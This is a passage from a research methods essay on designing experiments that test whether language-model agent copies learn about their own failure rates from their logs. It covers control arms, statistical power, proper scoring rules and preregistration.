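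In the bug-fixing experiment, the forecasts should cover a few jobs that don't involve the faulty tool, because a copy that has learned about its tool should lower its forecasts only for jobs that use it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons in a similar way before letting an agent keep them, trying each one on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply, and on tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons that helped with the first group did harm in the second, especially broad ones.

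In step 8, some copies should keep their old failure rates. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell whether forecasts changed because the behavior changed or because the log got longer.

### Six arms and three contrasts

Step 6 has six versions, called arms, which differ in what the predictor reads or in which model is the predictor. In every arm, the question is about the same copy's next jobs and leaves out where the log came from. The error is the average gap between the forecast and the success rate of an actor that works without the log.

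| Arm | What the predictor reads | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Own record | The copy's own log | 0.14 |
| Empty | Nothing | 0.27 |
| Unrelated text | Text of the same length on another subject | 0.26 |
| Shuffled outcomes | The copy's log, with successes and failures shuffled among the jobs | 0.22 |
| Twin's record | The log of a copy with different failure rates | 0.29 |
| Outsider | The copy's own log, read by a different model | 0.15 |

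Three differences answer the main questions:

- Source: 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12. The copy's own log makes its forecasts 12 points more accurate than unrelated text does.
- Dependence on the particular record: 0.29 − 0.14 = 0.15. The copy needs its own log, and a twin's log won't do.
- Privileged access: 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01. The copy gets almost nothing from its log that an outsider doesn't.

The empty and unrelated-text arms differ by only 0.01, so adding text makes little difference by itself here. The shuffled arm helps explain the gain of 0.12. Knowing how often it succeeds overall brings the copy from 0.26 to 0.22, and knowing which jobs it fails brings it from 0.22 to 0.14. Part of the second drop occurs because the false outcomes in the shuffled arm make that arm's result worse.

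The dependence contrast is larger than the source contrast because the twin's log is misleading, which accounts for the extra 0.03.

The access contrast would almost certainly be near zero here, since most failures come from the tool and the agent has no inside information about it. A fair test would use jobs that the agent fails because of its own weaknesses, such as a poor grasp of Rust. But training might already have given the model information about those weaknesses, which would weaken the test of the source claim. I would therefore test privileged access in a separate experiment, with several outsiders and with each model reading every other model's log.

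Most of these arms have precedents. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), for instance, tested whether small models repair their code better after reading about their errors. Its placebos kept the format of the error messages but removed their content or assigned them to the wrong tasks.

One more arm is worth adding because it takes almost no extra work. The researchers could tell the predictor the copy's true success rates for the six new kinds of job and then ask for its forecasts. If it can't repeat those numbers, the question is badly designed and the other arms' results mean little. Babu and colleagues included a similar check. Other models couldn't reproduce a model's choices from its self-description, but they reproduced them almost perfectly when the prompt listed the answers. This showed that they could follow such a prompt and that the problem was with the descriptions.

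### What would different results mean?

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copy's own log beats unrelated text, and a twin's log moves the forecasts toward the twin's success rates | The agent has learned about itself from experience |
| The agent also beats outsiders that read the same log | It adds private information, or knew more than the outsiders to begin with |
| Forecasts fall about equally for all jobs, including jobs without the faulty tool | Reading about failures has made the agent more cautious |
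| Shuffled outcomes help as much as the true ones | It has learned how often it succeeds, but not at what |
| A twin's log helps as much as its own | It has learned about the jobs, not about itself |
| Forecasts are accurate for an actor that has read the log, but not for one that hasn't | The actor imitates the log |
| The success rate rises to meet a forecast that hasn't changed | The log contains useful advice |
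| Forecasts match the assigned rates before the copy has any experience of them | The setup has leaked the rates, or the agent can detect them on the spot |
| No log changes the forecasts, but the agent can repeat the true rates when told | It doesn't use its record |

Real results will often fit several rows. The invented errors, for example, suggest that the agent learned both how often it fails and where.

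Knowledge about the task is the easiest kind to mistake for self-knowledge. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes. One goal was to build many towers of five blocks. The world started with only enough blocks for two towers, but an agent could make more by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

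If that agent had correctly forecast six towers with the notes and two without them, it would have passed a simple ablation test of self-knowledge, even though it had learned only how to make blocks. The random failure rates in the bug-fixing experiment prevent such a false positive, because what is true of one copy is usually false of the other.

To detect imitation, the researchers need both actors from step 7. They can also compare logs that show the same number of successes but different habits, as Choi and colleagues did with histories from different models.

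### How many copies are enough?

The researchers first have to decide how small a difference they want to detect. Suppose this is an error difference of 0.05, or five percentage points. For each condition, meaning one kind of job for one copy, they subtract the error in one arm from the error in another. Say these differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of conditions is

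n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 7.85 × 16 ≈ 126.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference would require four times as many conditions.

This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but the six from one copy aren't, because they share a log. If that log begins with an unlucky streak, all six forecasts may be too low. With 126 conditions from one copy, the researchers would learn a lot about that copy but very little about whether another copy would do the same.

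To correct for this, they multiply the number of conditions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conditions per copy and ρ is the correlation between differences from the same copy. With six conditions per copy:

| Correlation within a copy | Conditions needed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 252 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 441 | 74 |
| 1 | 756 | 126 |

The protocol's figure of 42 copies is based on an assumed correlation of 0.2. The researchers would have to estimate the real value in a pilot study. Adding more kinds of job would not greatly reduce the number of copies needed. With twelve conditions per copy and the same correlation, they would still need 34.

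The analysis also has to account for this structure. The simplest way is to average the differences within each copy and then treat the 42 averages as the data. *When Does Memory Help?* did something similar by resampling whole groups of linked episodes instead of single ones. Each log should also serve as the twin's record for only one other copy, so that one strange log can't affect many results.

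All 42 copies have the same weights, so the results apply only to that model. To draw conclusions about language models in general, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a range of models, and the number of models would then matter more than the number of copies.

With 252 conditions and this correlation, each contrast has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.035. The interval for privileged access is −0.025 to +0.045. The researchers could then say that any advantage over the outsider is probably smaller than five points, which is more useful than saying they didn't find one.

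### How should researchers score the forecasts?

A scoring rule should give the best expected score to a forecaster that states what it believes. Statisticians call such a rule proper. The absolute error isn't proper for single jobs. If an agent believes that a job has a 70% chance of success and says so, its expected error is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If it says 100% instead, its expected error is only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. With the squared error, also known as the Brier score, the honest forecast does better:

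0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

compared with 0.30 for saying 100%.

This matters less when the agent forecasts a rate and the researchers measure it over many jobs, but 25 jobs still leave some noise. If the true rate is 50%, even a perfect forecast will miss the measured rate by about 8 points on average. Noise adds more absolute error to good forecasts than to bad ones, which makes the differences between arms look smaller. It adds the same expected amount of squared error to every arm, so it cancels on average when the researchers subtract one arm's error from another's. They could report absolute errors, which are easier to understand, and check that squared errors lead to the same conclusions.

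An agent that always says 50% could also have an error of 0.22, as good as the shuffled arm, without having learned anything, because the researchers draw the failure rates at random. To detect this, the researchers could also correlate forecasts with success rates across the 42 copies, separately for each kind of job. This works better than a correlation over the six conditions of a single copy.

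Some models refuse to forecast their own failures or give answers that the software can't read. Atkinson and colleagues left out reports they couldn't parse. That is fine if such reports are rare and random, but a model may refuse mostly when its record is bad. Babu and colleagues found that their software had counted replies such as "I cannot select A or B" as a choice of A. They rescored the main results with stricter rules and found almost no change.

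Nakayashiki used a safer method, recalculating the results with every missing answer set first to the value least favorable to the conclusion, then to the most favorable. If five of the 252 forecasts were missing from the own-record arm, each missing difference could be anywhere between −1 and +1. The source contrast of 0.12 could then be as low as 0.10, which wouldn't change the conclusion. The access contrast of 0.01 could be anywhere from −0.01 to +0.03.

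### Why fix the analysis in advance?

With six arms, two actors and several ways to score a forecast, researchers can almost always find a comparison that looks like self-knowledge. In the data Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods, models' forecasts seemed to fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior, mostly in the tests of forbidden tools (by 0.21) and exam accuracy (by 0.17). They recorded this as a prediction before scoring the data they had set aside. In that data, the advantage was −0.11 for forbidden tools and +0.03 for exam accuracy. Of their 13 predictions, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

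They also decided beforehand what they would write for each possible result. They would claim that two methods were equally good only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.05 of zero. If the interval was wider, they would say only that they had found no difference. The researchers in the bug-fixing experiment could use the same margin for privileged access. They could also test the three contrasts in a fixed order, starting with source and stopping at the first one that fails, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%.

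Nakayashiki went further by publishing timestamped instructions, code and analysis before the main experiment began, and the software wouldn't start unless the files still matched the published versions. Nakayashiki also ran the planned analysis on simulated data with no real effect. In one scenario, an ordinary t-test gave a false positive 10.6% of the time. Requiring a second, more conservative test kept false positives to 0.6% or less. A simulation like this would be especially useful here because 42 copies with correlated conditions may not behave as the standard formulas assume.

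### What does it cost, and which arms matter most?

Each copy does 120 jobs to gain experience and 300 more to measure its behavior with and without the log. For 42 copies, that makes 17,640 jobs, which would cost $8,820 at a hypothetical price of $0.50 per job. Repeating everything with different failure rates would double the cost. Simpler tasks can be much cheaper. *When Does Memory Help?* ran 23,440 short episodes for $42.57, mostly with small models, and Nakayashiki made about 124,000 requests to eleven models for $543.

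The forecasts are a small part of the work, since an extra arm needs only 252 of them and no new jobs. If the memory is a text log, there is little reason to leave out any of the six arms. The researchers would save much more work by using fewer copies or measuring only one of the two actors, but with fewer copies they would miss smaller effects, and with one actor they couldn't recognize imitation. If the memory is in the weights, every arm except the empty one and the outsider requires training another version of each copy, so the researchers may have to choose which arms to include.

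If researchers can run only two arms, they should compare the copy's own log with a twin's log. The two logs have the same length and format and describe the same kinds of job, so neither caution nor task knowledge can easily explain why forecasts match one copy's failures and not the other's. A third arm should use unrelated text. Without it, the researchers couldn't tell whether the copy's own log had improved its forecasts or the twin's log had only made them worse.
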